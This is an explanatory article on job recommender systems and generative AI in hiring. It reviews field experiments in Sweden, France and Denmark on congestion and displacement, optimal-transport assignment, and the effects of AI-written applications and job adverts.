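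This design lets researchers check whether a person is more likely to end up at a workplace when the site displays its vacancy than when the system picks the vacancy but holds it back. They can also look at users without recommendations, who applied equally often for displayed and held-back vacancies. If these users have less success with the displayed ones, the recommendations have brought in competitors. In the last five months of the experiment, the team also showed no recommendations in half of the local markets outside Stockholm.

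Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot report in *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, a later version of their paper, that employment was 0.6% higher over the six months after people first received recommendations. Recommending a vacancy raised the probability that the person would work there by 5%. The March 2023 draft estimated these effects at 0.7% and 10%, so the estimate for employment fell much less than the estimate for particular matches.

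An increase of 0.6% is small. Before the trial, the job seekers whose employment the researchers could follow had worked in about 40% of months. A 0.6% increase from that level means roughly 24 more people in work for every 10,000 who get recommendations.

The 2023 draft gives some idea of how this happened. Clicks on the recommended vacancies rose by 44%, but clicks on others fell slightly and total clicks rose by only 0.4%, so people mostly switched which vacancies they looked at. Employers whose vacancies were eligible for the lists got about 2% more applications. A typical vacancy received 5.4 applications a week, so this amounts to about one extra application every nine weeks, and it did not measurably raise the hiring rate.

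There were too few extra applicants to cause much congestion. In the draft, users without recommendations were 1.5% less likely to get a job at a displayed vacancy than at one held back. The draft estimated a net increase of 2% in employment at recommended workplaces. The extra applications alone would have raised employment there by 3.1%, but about one percentage point was lost because they succeeded less often than the applications people would have sent anyway. Congestion reduced the effect by only about 0.05 points. The later version revises the effect on matches but still finds limited congestion, both across vacancies and across whole local markets. This is probably partly because the lists were personal and left out the most popular vacancies. A Danish trial that gave similar advice to many job seekers in the same market had a worse result.

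### Good advice that few people followed

The French email campaign described earlier promoted La Bonne Boîte, a public website that since 2015 has predicted which firms will hire, including firms that haven't advertised a job. The campaign's overall effect on job finding was indistinguishable from zero. In *The Potential of Recommender Systems for Directing Job Search*, Behaghel, Dromundo and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at what happened after the emails went out in November and December 2019.

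In the control group, 15.4% of people found work on a short-term contract within four months. In the group that received emails, the share was 0.14 percentage points higher, a relative increase of about 1%. If the emails had no effect, a difference at least that large would turn up about 9% of the time. This is weak evidence that the emails helped, because the researchers also looked at long-term contracts and at all contracts together and found no clear effect on either.

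The stronger evidence comes from the choice of firms. The researchers used a model of the labour market to set the probability of recommending each firm to each person, aiming to maximise total hires. Firms expected to hire a lot got higher probabilities, while firms in distant occupations or likely to receive too many applicants got lower ones. A random draw then determined which firms appeared in each person's emails, so among similar pairs of people and firms, only chance decided whether the person got the recommendation. A recommendation raised the probability that the firm would hire that person by 18%, but from only about 0.04%.

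About one in 143 applications to the recommended firms succeeded, compared with one in 386 for applications spread across all the firms on the website. But the emails prompted few extra applications. In a survey, job seekers said they had contacted 7.3% of the firms recommended to them, and Behaghel and colleagues estimate that they would have applied to 6.2% of those firms anyway. Even someone with the maximum of eight recommended firms would have sent only about 0.08 extra applications on average. At one success in 143, this adds 0.06 percentage points to the person's chance of finding work.

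The researchers also varied how often they recommended a firm. About 0.77% of applications succeeded at firms recommended to about 41 people each, compared with 0.66% at firms recommended to about 85. This fits with congestion, but the drop seems too large. The additional recommendations raised the number of applications per firm by only about 4%. If a firm hires the same number of people from 4% more applicants, the success rate should fall by about 4%, but it fell by 13%, so part of the drop is probably due to chance.

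### Suggesting other occupations

A tool can also suggest other occupations rather than specific vacancies or firms. In a UK experiment published in 2019, Michèle Belot, Philipp Kircher and Paul Muller showed job seekers occupations related to their own, based partly on moves that other workers had made. According to Le Barbanchon and colleagues, people who had been searching narrowly became more likely to get interviews. The experiment was small and took place in a computer lab, where participants could hardly avoid seeing the suggestions. Belot and co-authors later found gains in employment as well, among the long-term unemployed and among people whose own occupations had few openings.

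A much larger French trial, with 212,277 people, had a different outcome. *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?* (Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, 2022) evaluated a website that gave general job-hunting tips and personal suggestions of occupations and places to look. People who used the website adopted some of its tips and used the public employment service more. But according to a summary from the Aix-Marseille School of Economics (AMSE, 2022), the website had no effect on the time people spent searching, the range of jobs they considered or any employment outcome, in either the short or the medium run.

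In a column also published by AMSE, members of the research team point out that the programmes with better results had been designed for research, with researchers involved in the content, whereas a non-profit and the employment service designed the French website together. The comparison is a good reason for caution about scaling up, but the trials also measured different things. Ben Dhia and co-authors used an encouragement design, in which people are invited at random and then choose whether to use the tool. In a lab, nearly everyone meant to see the advice sees it. If an invitation persuades an extra 10% of people to use a website, and using it raises their chance of finding work by two percentage points, the average among everyone invited rises by only 0.2 points.

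Applications may also be less likely to succeed outside a job seeker's own occupation. In the La Bonne Boîte trial, about 0.75% of applications succeeded in the job seeker's own occupation and 0.50% in neighbouring ones, although this difference could be due to chance. A bookkeeper who applies for payroll jobs may be competing with people who have run payrolls for years. Suggesting payroll jobs helps her only if there are enough additional openings to make up for the stronger competition.

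### Recommending workers to employers

The largest effect comes from recommending workers to employers rather than jobs to workers. In *The effects of algorithmic labor market recommendations* (2017), John Horton reports an experiment in an online labour market, where people are hired and work over the internet. When an employer posted a vacancy, the software suggested workers to invite. Technical vacancies that received suggestions had a 20% higher fill rate than those in the control group. The workers hired this way were statistically indistinguishable from those employers recruited on their own, and Horton found no evidence that they displaced other candidates.

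Recommending workers to employers might work better than recommending jobs to job seekers because an employer with an open vacancy wants to hire soon, and a worker who receives an invitation knows the employer is already interested. A job seeker who follows a recommendation still has to persuade the employer to hire them. The effect was also strongest for vacancies likely to attract few applicants, where one more good candidate makes the most difference.

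A 20% rise in filled vacancies can mean a smaller rise in employment, because a worker who accepts one job may have turned down another employer's, which may then stay open. Freelance technical work also differs a good deal from work such as hospital jobs, where applicants have to live nearby and hold the right licence.

### Why the effects are small, and who benefits

A recommendation gets someone hired only if they notice it, apply for a job they would not otherwise have found, and are chosen over the other applicants. Most recommendations fail at one of these steps. Better ranking improves the odds, but they remain very low. At France Travail, a list of ten vacancies leads to an estimated 3 or so hires per 10,000 people when the ranking uses stated preferences, and about 12 when it uses the Vadore.2 algorithm.

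Effects of this size are very hard to detect. The La Bonne Boîte trial followed 800,000 people, yet it could reliably detect an effect on overall job finding only of about a quarter of a percentage point or more. A smaller trial of a website that many people ignore could easily miss a real benefit. A large effect would have shown up, though, so the results still count against the claim that such tools transform job search. But emails cost almost nothing to send, and Behaghel and colleagues think theirs very likely paid for themselves despite the small effect.

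Most of these systems predate LLMs, and the Swedish researchers now call theirs "traditional AI" in their paper's title. None of the trials tested a conversational adviser. An LLM might persuade more people to act on a recommendation, for example by explaining why a firm that has not advertised is worth contacting. In the La Bonne Boîte trial, most of the potential benefit was lost because too few people acted on the recommendations. But more persuasive advice would also send more applicants to the same firms, so congestion could exceed the small effects measured so far, which come from trials in which few people changed their job search.

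The two trials partly disagree on who benefits. In Sweden, Le Barbanchon and colleagues found larger gains for people who were unemployed, had less education or were already searching over a wide area. In France, Behaghel's team found no reliable differences between groups, only weak signs of larger gains for women, the long-term unemployed and people with more rather than less education.

The findings are more consistent on which vacancies are worth recommending. The Swedish effects were larger for older adverts, which tend to appear below newer ones in search results, and the 2023 draft also reported larger effects for vacancies with fewer clicks. Horton's recommendations likewise helped most where few people were likely to apply. Recommendations seem to help most when they point job seekers to vacancies they would have missed and few others are pursuing.

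## Crowding: what happens when many job seekers get the same advice

A tip about a little-known vacancy becomes less useful when everybody receives it. In the earlier market of 100 job seekers and 100 vacancies, random applications fill about 63 jobs. If a recommender sends all 100 people to the same 20 vacancies, employers can fill at most 20, less than a third as many as with random applications. If it recommends a different suitable vacancy to each person, employers can fill all 100.

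A tool can cause congestion without displacement, and vice versa. If a tool sends everybody to the same 20 vacancies, it causes congestion, but nobody loses a job to a better-informed rival. In the earlier example, the tool that polished half of the applications displaced people, but employers still filled 63 jobs.

An ordinary randomised trial can miss both. Suppose job seekers normally overlook 20 of 100 vacancies and apply at random to the other 80. A website then tells some of them about the 20, and those who are told apply at random to these instead.

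| People told | Chance of a job, if told | Chance of a job, if not told | Jobs filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 57% | 57 |
| 10 | 80% | 60% | 62 |
| 20 | 64% | 63% | 64 |
| 50 | 37% | 75% | 56 |
| 90 | 22% | 95% | 29 |

In a trial where ten people were told about the website, their chances of getting a job would be 20 percentage points higher than everyone else's. An employment service might then offer the website to everybody, and the number of jobs filled would fall from 57 to 20. The trial would have measured the difference between the two groups correctly, but its result would apply only to a market in which one person in ten had the information.

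### Varying how many people get help

*Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known job search study to vary the share of people who get help. It describes a French experiment on job placement help for young, educated job seekers. The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of job seekers to help (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%), then randomly chose who in each market would get the help.

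The researchers could then compare job seekers who got no help in markets where others did with job seekers in markets where nobody got help. In *Trial and Adopt in Action to Improve Employment Policies in France*, Crépon likens the worry about displacement to a game of musical chairs.

After eight months, young people who got help from the programme were more likely to have a stable job than those who didn't. But the gains faded, and they seem to have come partly at the expense of people without help, especially in weak labour markets and where educated workers mostly competed with each other. Crépon and colleagues concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

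### Denmark's online advice

In *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (2023), Altmann, Glenny and colleagues applied the method to a website. In March 2019 they enrolled all 92,098 people in Denmark who were receiving unemployment insurance benefits. Claimants have to log in to the public job site at least once a week, and the advice appeared prominently on their personal page, so they were unlikely to miss it.

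One group saw the number of vacancies within 50 kilometres in the occupations they had listed. Another saw up to three alternative occupations, which the site took from the five that unemployed people from the same occupation had most often moved into between 2013 and 2016. A third group saw both, and the control group saw only general information about the site. Nobody got advice in ten municipalities, 60% of job seekers got it in another 44, and 90% in the remaining 44. Because people also look for work across municipal borders, the researchers calculated the share with advice in each person's own municipality and all its neighbours. That share ranged from 10% to 91%.

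A simple comparison across the country would have made the advice look nearly useless. After a year, people who saw vacancy numbers had earned 1.9% more than the control group, and the other two groups had no clear gain. Dividing the country by the share of people with advice gave a very different result for earnings over the year:

| Share of job seekers with advice | Vacancy numbers | Other occupations | Both |
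|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | +8.5% | +8.7% | +7.8% |
| 50–75% | +2.1% | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Over 75% | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Working hours followed the same pattern. In areas where fewer than half of job seekers had advice, hours rose by about 9.5% for people who saw either kind of information alone.

In contrast to the French programme, people without help did not suffer. Their earnings even rose slightly as more of their neighbours got advice, though this could be due to chance. The people with advice got in each other's way, as in the example of the 20 overlooked vacancies. For those who saw other occupations, Altmann and colleagues estimated that annual earnings in kroner changed by

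18,412 · D + 7,915 · S − 26,198 · D · S,

where D is 1 for a person with advice and 0 for a person without, and S is the share of local job seekers with advice. If almost nobody else has advice, S is close to 0 and the person gains about 18,400 kroner, or 12.6% of average earnings. If everybody has it, D and S are both 1 and the gain is 129 kroner, practically nothing. Taken literally, the formula puts the average gain across all job seekers, with and without advice, at its highest when about half of them get advice. It would then be around 6,600 kroner each.

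These figures are probably less exact than they look. Even the municipalities with less advice gave it to 60% of people, so anyone with advice in an area below 50% must have lived next to one of the ten municipalities that gave none. The largest gains therefore depend on a few parts of the country. But the researchers checked benefit claimants from a year earlier and found no sign that these areas already had better or worse outcomes. The rise in earnings is also surprisingly large, given that the suggested occupations' share of applications rose by only about 0.6 percentage points, from 26.5%, although the site's records may miss applications beyond the two or so a week that claimants must register. In a later summary for IZA World of Labor, the team puts the gain in areas with little advice at "more than 5%".

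Data on applications offer some support for crowding as the cause. Where few people received advice, the recipients applied to occupations with fewer applications per vacancy than the control group did. This advantage shrank or disappeared where most people received advice. The pattern was weaker over the full year than in the first four weeks, perhaps because people noticed the competition and looked elsewhere.

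An employment service could limit crowding by advising only the job seekers who gain most. In areas where few job seekers got advice, suggesting other occupations raised working hours about four times as much for people whose own occupations had few vacancies per job seeker as for the rest. Showing people vacancy numbers helped the longer-term unemployed more than other job seekers. *The more, the better?* (Mahlstedt, Sebald and Simon, 2024), a second Danish trial, gave advice to 30% of job seekers in some municipalities and 75% in others until June 2025. Its registry entry contains no results.

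### Why Sweden found little congestion

In Sweden, by contrast, Le Barbanchon and colleagues found little congestion, probably in part because each user's list was based on their own clicks. In Denmark, two bookkeepers would get suggestions from the same five occupations. A Swedish vacancy with 60 clicks in the previous month had an even chance of appearing on at least one user's list. If it did appear, it was on about 100 of the roughly 660,000 lists the system produced each day.

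The trials also differed in what they recommended, but that can't be the whole explanation. The Danish trial showed people vacancy numbers without suggesting a new occupation, and the benefit also disappeared when most people saw the numbers.

The share of job seekers who get advice may matter more. Only half of Swedish users got recommendations, and the Danish gains were largest when less than half of job seekers got advice. The Swedish results therefore don't show what would happen if 90% of users got recommendations. The recommendations also raised employment by less than 1%, so even a large proportional reduction in that gain from congestion would be hard to detect.

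The effect of market size on crowding is harder to assess because neither trial varied market size at random. A small local market may not have enough vacancies to absorb a change in where people apply, and a Danish municipality had about 940 benefit claimants on average. The Swedish comparison of whole markets also divided each commuting area into only two skill groups. If recommendations had crowded job seekers into warehouse jobs, the many other low-skilled vacancies in the same group could have hidden the effect.

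Estimates of market-wide effects are fragile. *Encouraging and Directing Job Search*, a 2022 version of the La Bonne Boîte study, estimated that the French emails had reduced congestion and increased job finding overall. In the 2024 version, Behaghel and colleagues call their market-wide estimates too imprecise to be informative.

### Spreading people across vacancies

The simplest way to reduce crowding is to recommend popular vacancies less. A system can leave them out, as Sweden's did, or lower a vacancy's score each time it recommends that vacancy. This is easy to do, but popularity is a rough guide to competition, because a hospital hiring 50 nurses can use far more applicants than a surgery hiring one.

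A more thorough method chooses everyone's recommendations together. Suppose an experienced lorry driver has a 60% chance of getting a job at a supermarket depot and a 50% chance at a quarry, while a newly qualified driver has a 50% chance at the depot but only 10% at the quarry. A system that picks the best option for each person separately sends both to the depot. If the depot considers the experienced driver first, the new driver can get the job only if the depot rejects the experienced one, so the new driver's chance falls to 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. On average, the two get 0.8 jobs between them. If the experienced driver goes to the quarry instead, each has a 50% chance, and the average rises to one job.

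Optimal transport is a mathematical method for finding such assignments when there are thousands of people and vacancies. It maximises

Σ γ(i,j) · p(i,j),

where p(i,j) is the chance that job seeker i would get vacancy j without competition, and γ(i,j) is the weight that the plan gives to this pair. Every job seeker must have the same total weight, and so must every vacancy, so the plan can't send everybody to the same place. An extra term usually rewards plans that spread the weights more evenly, which also makes the calculation fast enough for large markets.

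*Designing labor market recommender systems* simulated this with 60,299 French job seekers and 18,873 vacancies in transport and logistics. The standard system recommended to each person the vacancy where they had the best chance, and these top choices covered less than 10% of vacancies. The researchers tried two ways of using the optimal transport plan. One recommended the vacancy with the highest weight for each person, and the other drew a vacancy at random in proportion to the weights. The figures are medians:

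| Method | Rivals for the recommended vacancy | Chance of hire before competition | Chance of hire after competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best vacancy for each person | 229 | 5.6% | 0.1% or less |
| Optimal transport, highest weight | 29 | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Optimal transport, random draw | 3 | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The random draw nearly eliminated competition, but it often sent people to jobs they had little chance of getting. Choosing the highest weight worked better because it sent people to more suitable vacancies, even though it left some competition.

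The simulation exaggerates the problem for present-day recommenders because it assumes that everyone applies for the job recommended to them. In the French field trials, people applied for fewer than one in 100 recommended vacancies. At that rate, a vacancy recommended to 230 people would attract about two extra applications. Chatbots that apply automatically could bring real markets much closer to the simulation.

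Joint assignment also creates a conflict between the individual and the group. The experienced driver would have had a better chance at the depot and might reasonably object to a public service that recommended the quarry in order to help someone else. The French researchers acknowledge that such sacrifices could be an obstacle to using the method.

Nathan, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *JoLA*, build the correction into the recommender's training. They estimate each advert's market share (its share of all recommendations) and penalise the model for giving some adverts too much exposure and others too little. To estimate the share, they use a smooth approximation of the number of people who have the advert at the top of their list, because the exact count jumps in whole steps and training needs a quantity that changes gradually. They also aim to help "orphan" adverts, which receive few or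 no applications and may discourage firms from advertising again. In tests on public datasets, the method gave most adverts the intended exposure, with some trade-off against standard measures of recommendation quality. No job seekers used the system in these tests.

### Showing how many others have applied

A job board can also show people how much competition each vacancy has and let them decide where to apply. *Information About Congestion Redirects Job Search* describes several large experiments on an online platform that varied whether job seekers saw a vacancy's age and number of applicants. Pointing out which vacancies had few or no applicants raised applications to them by 0.9% to 6.4%, depending on the experiment. Applications to more crowded vacancies did not fall by as much, and the quality of applications stayed about the same. When the platform removed the age of vacancies, total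 applications fell by 1.8%, and applications to vacancies with few or no applicants fell by 4.8%.

These changes are modest, and the experiments measured applications, not hires. But the approach avoids the lorry driver's objection because it doesn't hide better vacancies from anyone. It also partly corrects itself, since a vacancy no longer appears uncrowded once enough people apply.

### France's trial in 3,060 small markets

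A French trial now under way in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region tests for crowding in far more local markets than the Danish and Swedish trials did. It uses VADORE, the recommender that came out of the French ranking trials. According to its registration, *Testing Recommender System with jobseekers in France* (Nathan, 2025), the researchers combined occupations and local areas into 3,060 micro-markets. They used past applications to decide which to merge, so that people would compete mostly within their own micro-market. They then put similar micro-markets into groups of four and randomly gave each member of a group a different treatment:

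- no recommendations
- VADORE recommendations for 25% of job seekers
- VADORE recommendations for 90% of job seekers
- recommendations from the employment service's existing system for 25% of job seekers.

People in the trial receive ten vacancies by email every week: the five best available for them and five other good ones they have not yet seen. Comparing markets where 25% of job seekers get the emails with markets where 90% do will show whether VADORE's users crowd each other out. Comparing people who don't get the emails across these markets will show whether they lose jobs to VADORE's users. The fourth treatment tests whether VADORE works better than the system it might replace. In the 90% markets, people who register after the trial starts have only a 75% chance of getting the emails, so the actual share will probably fall over time.

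The trial began in February 2025 with about 300,000 job seekers and was expected to reach about 500,000. Its outcomes include employment, earnings, jobs that last more than six months and how quickly vacancies fill. The registered end date is 31 December 2026, and no results were available as of early December. The team's website, Vadore's *Using Data to Improve Job Search*, describes the trial as still in progress, and Bied and colleagues' March 2026 paper covers only the earlier trials.

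The VADORE team plans to test optimal transport in separate experiments and does not use it in the emails. A related project, J-PAL's *Recommender System in the Labor-Market*, recommends candidates to the employment service advisers who draw up shortlists for employers. It also randomises first by micro-market and then by firm.

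## When applications and job adverts cost almost nothing to write

Recommender systems influence where people apply, and generative AI also influences how often, because a chatbot can tailor an application in seconds and some tools will send it too. Daniel Chait, who runs the American hiring software company Greenhouse, calls the result an "AI doom loop". *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so bad* (Royle, 2026) describes how job seekers who get no reply use AI to apply for more jobs, employers use AI to filter the extra applications, and the people they filter out apply for even more.

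The worry is that AI makes it easier to apply, so people apply for more jobs. With no more time to read applications than before, employers would consider each one less carefully. Applicants and employers would both do more work, and the matches would be no better, or worse.

This can happen even if everybody acts sensibly. Suppose that 100 employers each have one vacancy and time to read ten applications properly, and that 100 job seekers each apply for the ten jobs that suit them best. If the applications are spread evenly, employers read them all. One job seeker then gets a tool that lets her apply for 50 jobs, and employers read nearly all 50 applications. Once everybody has the tool, each employer receives 50 applications but still reads only ten, so each job seeker again has about ten read. Those ten are now a random selection from the person's 50, including some for jobs the person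 barely wanted. Anyone who went back to sending ten while others sent 50 would be worse off, because employers would read only about two of them.

### How many applications employers receive

The companies with the best data on application volumes also sell software for handling them. The average advert on Greenhouse, a recruiting software company, attracted about 254 applicants in mid-2026, according to Royle. Axios, using data from Ashby, another recruiting company, reports that recruiters process about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), a study of cover letters, cites a LinkedIn report that applications rose by 45% in a year.

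Automated tools help explain how one person can send so many applications. Chait says that for about $20 people can buy a tool advertised as applying to every job on Greenhouse. Greenhouse had 175,000 live vacancies, so if the tool worked as advertised, each application would cost about a hundredth of a cent.

The figures still don't show how much of the rise is due to AI. Ashby's ratio depends on hires as well as applications. If each vacancy gets 100 applications, there are 100 applications per hire when employers fill every vacancy and 150 when they leave a third unfilled. Layoffs among recruiters can also make the rise in applications look bigger. Bronsdon (2026) reports in *The AI Hiring Doom Loop* that applications on Greenhouse rose 239%, to 22 million a month, while Royle reports that applications per recruiter rose 412%. If both figures start from the same date, the number of recruiters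 fell by about a third.

The problem also predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as job boards' "easy apply" buttons had already made it easy to send applications. Conversable Economist's *The problem of automated screening of job applicants* (2021) described employers that received too many applications and used software to reject people with, for example, a gap in full-time employment. In a survey quoted there, 88% of employers agreed that their process screened out qualified, highly skilled candidates who did not match the exact criteria.

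A weak job market has similar effects, since people who get fewer replies send more applications. The American economy lost 23,000 jobs in July 2026. AI might be one reason for weak hiring, but the evidence is mixed. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found no statistically significant change in job adverts or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. An article in the American magazine The Argument contends that AI's effects are more likely to appear in the hiring rate than in unemployment. Both could be right, because employers can advertise as much as before while hiring fewer people.

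LinkedIn's figure is the hardest to attribute to the job market alone, because American unemployment hardly changed over the period. AI has probably increased the number of applications considerably, but the tripling in Ashby's data is not a measure of AI's effect.

### Whether employers can keep up

*AI and hiring* (Hempton, 2026) describes how generative AI changed hiring at Bronte, an investment firm that Hempton co-founded. Bronte looked for curious people from unusual backgrounds, who are hard to identify from a CV, so it interviewed everyone who had a reasonable claim to a job and sent a CV tailored to the firm in any way. It held 40 to 60 of these interviews a year, and they usually lasted about five minutes. Generative AI has brought Bronte five times as many applicants, and Hempton now rejects most of them without speaking to them. Some of those who still get a call give excellent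 answers on the phone but turn out to be ordinary in person, and he suspects that AI was helping them.

At ten minutes each, 300 interviews would take 50 hours, a little over one working week, plus the time to arrange them. Hempton writes that doing that many in a year would leave no time for anything else, but the limit seems to be how much an employer is willing to spend on finding one good person.

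In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Anaïs Galdin says employers on the freelancing site she studied with Jesse Silbert receive around 60 applications within a few minutes. A large consulting firm told Hempton that it used to choose 300 of its 3,000 to 5,000 applicants for a long workshop, but the applications now look so similar that it can't work out how to choose.

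Employers can now process far more applications, but it's much less clear that they can judge more people well. Software can read 291 CVs in less time than a recruiter needs for one, so employers' attention is not strictly fixed. Warnock (2026), in *AI didn't fix hiring. It built a bigger black hole*, describes AI-written CVs going to AI screeners with no people in between, though she runs a staffing agency and so has an interest in human recruiters. But faster reading helps only if the applications contain useful information, and employers learn less about applicants from AI-written cover letters. In the surveys that Axios cites, 49% of hiring managers thought that AI had improved the quality of candidates, but only 21% of recruiters were "very confident" that their systems were not rejecting qualified people. Filling a vacancy takes almost 25% longer than before the pandemic, according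 to the job site Indeed.

### An experiment with AI-written job adverts

The clearest evidence on the effects of easier writing comes from the employers' side of the market. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) report an experiment on an online labour market for remote work such as programming and copy editing. In June and July 2023, the site offered randomly chosen new employers help with their first job advert. Employers who accepted described the job in a sentence or two, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, turned this into a full advert that they could edit.

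An earlier draft of the paper, *More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), reports a sample of 181,962 employers new to the site, who posted 50,125 jobs. They seemed to need help, since only a quarter of people who started a first advert on the site published it, compared with 92% of those who had posted before. Three quarters of the employers offered AI help used it, and most of them left the text unchanged, according to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*.

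The offer made employers 19% more likely to post a job and cut the time they spent writing by 44%, from about eight minutes. But the number of matches did not rise, because each advert was 15% less likely to lead to a hire, almost exactly cancelling the increase in adverts (1.19 × 0.85 ≈ 1.01).

Part of the explanation is that many of the additional adverts came from employers who had little intention of hiring. The effort of writing an advert used to put them off, but with AI, an employer who was only curious about who might apply could post one in a few minutes. Employers with the tool also put less effort into searching for candidates, as one would expect if they cared less about filling the job.

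AI also made serious employers' adverts vaguer. An employer who might have asked for four years' experience with two particular programming languages could end up with an advert for an experienced go-getter. Wiles and Horton compared the adverts' embeddings and found that those in the treatment group were more similar to one another.

The totals alone can't show how much each explanation matters. Suppose 100 adverts would normally lead to 40 hires, and AI adds 19 adverts while total hires stay at 40. If the extra adverts lead to no hires, the original 100 still lead to 40. If the extra adverts lead to four hires, the original 100 lead to only 36.

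Job seekers bore most of the losses. In the control group, employers who spent longer on an advert usually wrote more and attracted more applicants, so a longer advert signalled a more serious employer. With AI, adverts were all about the same length, and those that employers had spent the least time on attracted more applicants. The 2024 draft reports 106,565 additional applications in the treatment group but no additional hires. At five minutes each, those applications would have taken about 8,900 hours. Employers saved about three and a half minutes per advert, which would come to less than 3,000 hours even if every advert in the experiment had used AI. Wiles and Horton estimate that job seekers lost six times as much as employers saved, and they put the overall loss at $2.16 for each employer in the treatment group.

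The tool did help some employers. According to the 2024 draft, employers from countries where English is not the main language normally received fewer applications than others, and AI narrowed the gap. Newer models might also do better than GPT-3.5, for instance by prompting the employer to state how much experience the job requires before writing anything. But they would still make it easy for employers to post jobs they don't intend to fill. The experiment may also have overstated the tool's benefits, if adverts written with the tool drew applicants away from those in the control group.

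Even before AI could write job adverts, employers advertised jobs they did not intend to fill. *Imaginary jobs at fake firms*, from the Swiss business school IMD, cites a survey in which three in ten employers admitted to fake listings. Some wanted to see who was available, and others wanted their staff to believe that the company was growing or that staff could be replaced. Greenhouse estimates that employers are not actively trying to fill 18–22% of the jobs advertised in a typical quarter. This figure is more useful because the survey would count an employer with one fake advert among 500 real ones the same as an employer with only fake adverts. Chait adds that some of these adverts have innocent explanations. The manager who wanted to hire may have left, or a restaurant may keep an advert up because it always needs servers.

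### Evaluation as the bottleneck

In September 2026, Ashlagi, Johari, Kleinberg and Murthy, researchers at Stanford and Cornell, published a mathematical model of the applicants' side. In the model, the number of applications is a smaller problem than the difficulty of finding out which applicants are good. 冷眸 (2026) gives a detailed account in Chinese in *AI时代的劳动力市场，还能正常运转吗？*.

The model has one employer with one vacancy. The employer can see whether applicants have work experience, but neither side knows who suits the job. Each application gives a rough indication of suitability. The employer combines this with the applicant's work experience to estimate the chance that they are suitable, then decides whether to pay for a full evaluation, which reveals whether they are. It evaluates the most promising applicants first and can hire only someone it has evaluated. The model assumes that as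 AI spreads, applying gets cheaper, applications get less informative and evaluation gets more expensive.

The employer's estimate of a person's quality is a weighted average,

estimate = κ · m + (1 − κ) · μ,

where m is what the application indicates, μ is the average for people with the same experience, and κ is the weight that the application deserves. The less informative applications become, the smaller κ gets and the more the employer relies on experience.

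In an invented example, half of experienced applicants and a fifth of inexperienced ones suit a job. Before AI, 80% of suitable people and 20% of unsuitable people write a strong application. With AI, the shares are 60% and 40%. The chances that an applicant is suitable change as follows:

| Applicant | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, strong application | 80% | 60% |
| Experienced, weak application | 20% | 40% |
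| Inexperienced, strong application | 50% | 27% |
| Inexperienced, weak application | 6% | 14% |

If a full evaluation costs $300 and a suitable hire is worth $1,000 to the employer, an evaluation pays only when the chance that the applicant is suitable exceeds 300/1,000, or 30%. Before AI, the employer would evaluate both of the people with strong applications. With AI, it evaluates both of the experienced people, so the newcomer with a strong application loses her place to the experienced person with a weak one. This happens because the employer has worse information, not because it is prejudiced against newcomers. The model's main result is that suitable people without experience lose the most, because they have no other way to show the employer that they are suitable.

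The employer's choice can also be bad for society, because it ignores what the job is worth to the worker. If the job is worth another $1,000 to the worker, the two together benefit from an evaluation at any chance above 300/2,000, or 15%. The newcomer's 27% chance meets that threshold but not the employer's. Sometimes no applicant meets the employer's threshold, so it evaluates no one. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such failures become almost certain as applications lose all their information. This result describes an extreme case and does not predict how often employers will reject good newcomers.

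Their remedy is a cheap test between the application and the full evaluation, such as a sample of work or a short structured interview. Suppose a test costs $30, and 80% of suitable people pass it but only 20% of unsuitable people do. The newcomer has a 36% chance of passing, and if she does, the chance that she is suitable rises from 27% to 60%. Evaluating her is then worth $300 to the employer on average, so testing her gains the employer about $79 on average after paying for the test. Evaluating her without a test would lose the employer $27 on average. The employer can always skip the test, so having the option never leaves it worse off.

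The model assumes that evaluation gets more expensive, but AI could also make it cheaper. If a full evaluation in the example cost $200, the threshold would fall to 20% and the newcomer would get her chance without a test. The remedy also needs a test that AI can't take for the applicant, and Hempton's telephone interviews show that such a test is difficult to achieve. The model has only one employer, so it can't show whether the newcomer finds work elsewhere.

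Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, reach a similar result with a different model. Applicants decide how much to embellish letters and assignments, and some find this easier than others for reasons unrelated to the job. For example, a surgeon who is good at polishing a CV with AI may not be good at surgery. As these differences grow, an employer using even the best possible rule chooses almost the same people as one using only credentials and work history. The employer might still require a take-home assignment, because the applicants do the work. In an extreme case of the model, the assignment doesn't change who gets hired, yet the effort it takes offsets nearly everything that successful applicants gain from the job.

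Qian and Yu propose that employers accept people with strong records directly and offer some of the others an optional assignment as a second way in. This spares the first group pointless work. But when applicants vary widely in their skill at embellishing, few can get in through the assignment, so it would not help most newcomers much.

### Caps, fees, tokens and referrals

A platform could also limit how many applications each person may send. In the example with 100 employers, a cap of ten would restore the original situation, in which people applied for the jobs that suited them best and employers read every application. But a cap would hurt people who rarely succeed and make up for it by applying often. Someone with a 5% chance per application has a 40% chance of getting at least one job from ten applications. Someone with a 0.5% chance, perhaps because of a long illness, has a 5% chance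 from ten applications and a 39% chance from 100. A cap would raise everyone's chances per application by reducing competition, but not necessarily enough to offset the loss from sending fewer applications.

Fees discourage careless applications too, but they are hardest on people without an income. At the success rate in the French email trial, a fee of €1 per application would cost an average job seeker about €210 per job found. Charging employers is easier to defend. Wiles suggests a fee of ten cents or a dollar for each advert written with AI, which might deter people who don't intend to hire but would hardly matter to those who do. Wiles and Horton also cite evidence that cheaper entry can be good for workers. In a 2023 study by Filippas and colleagues of an online labour market that subsidised entry, workers' financial gains outweighed the cost of the additional job search.

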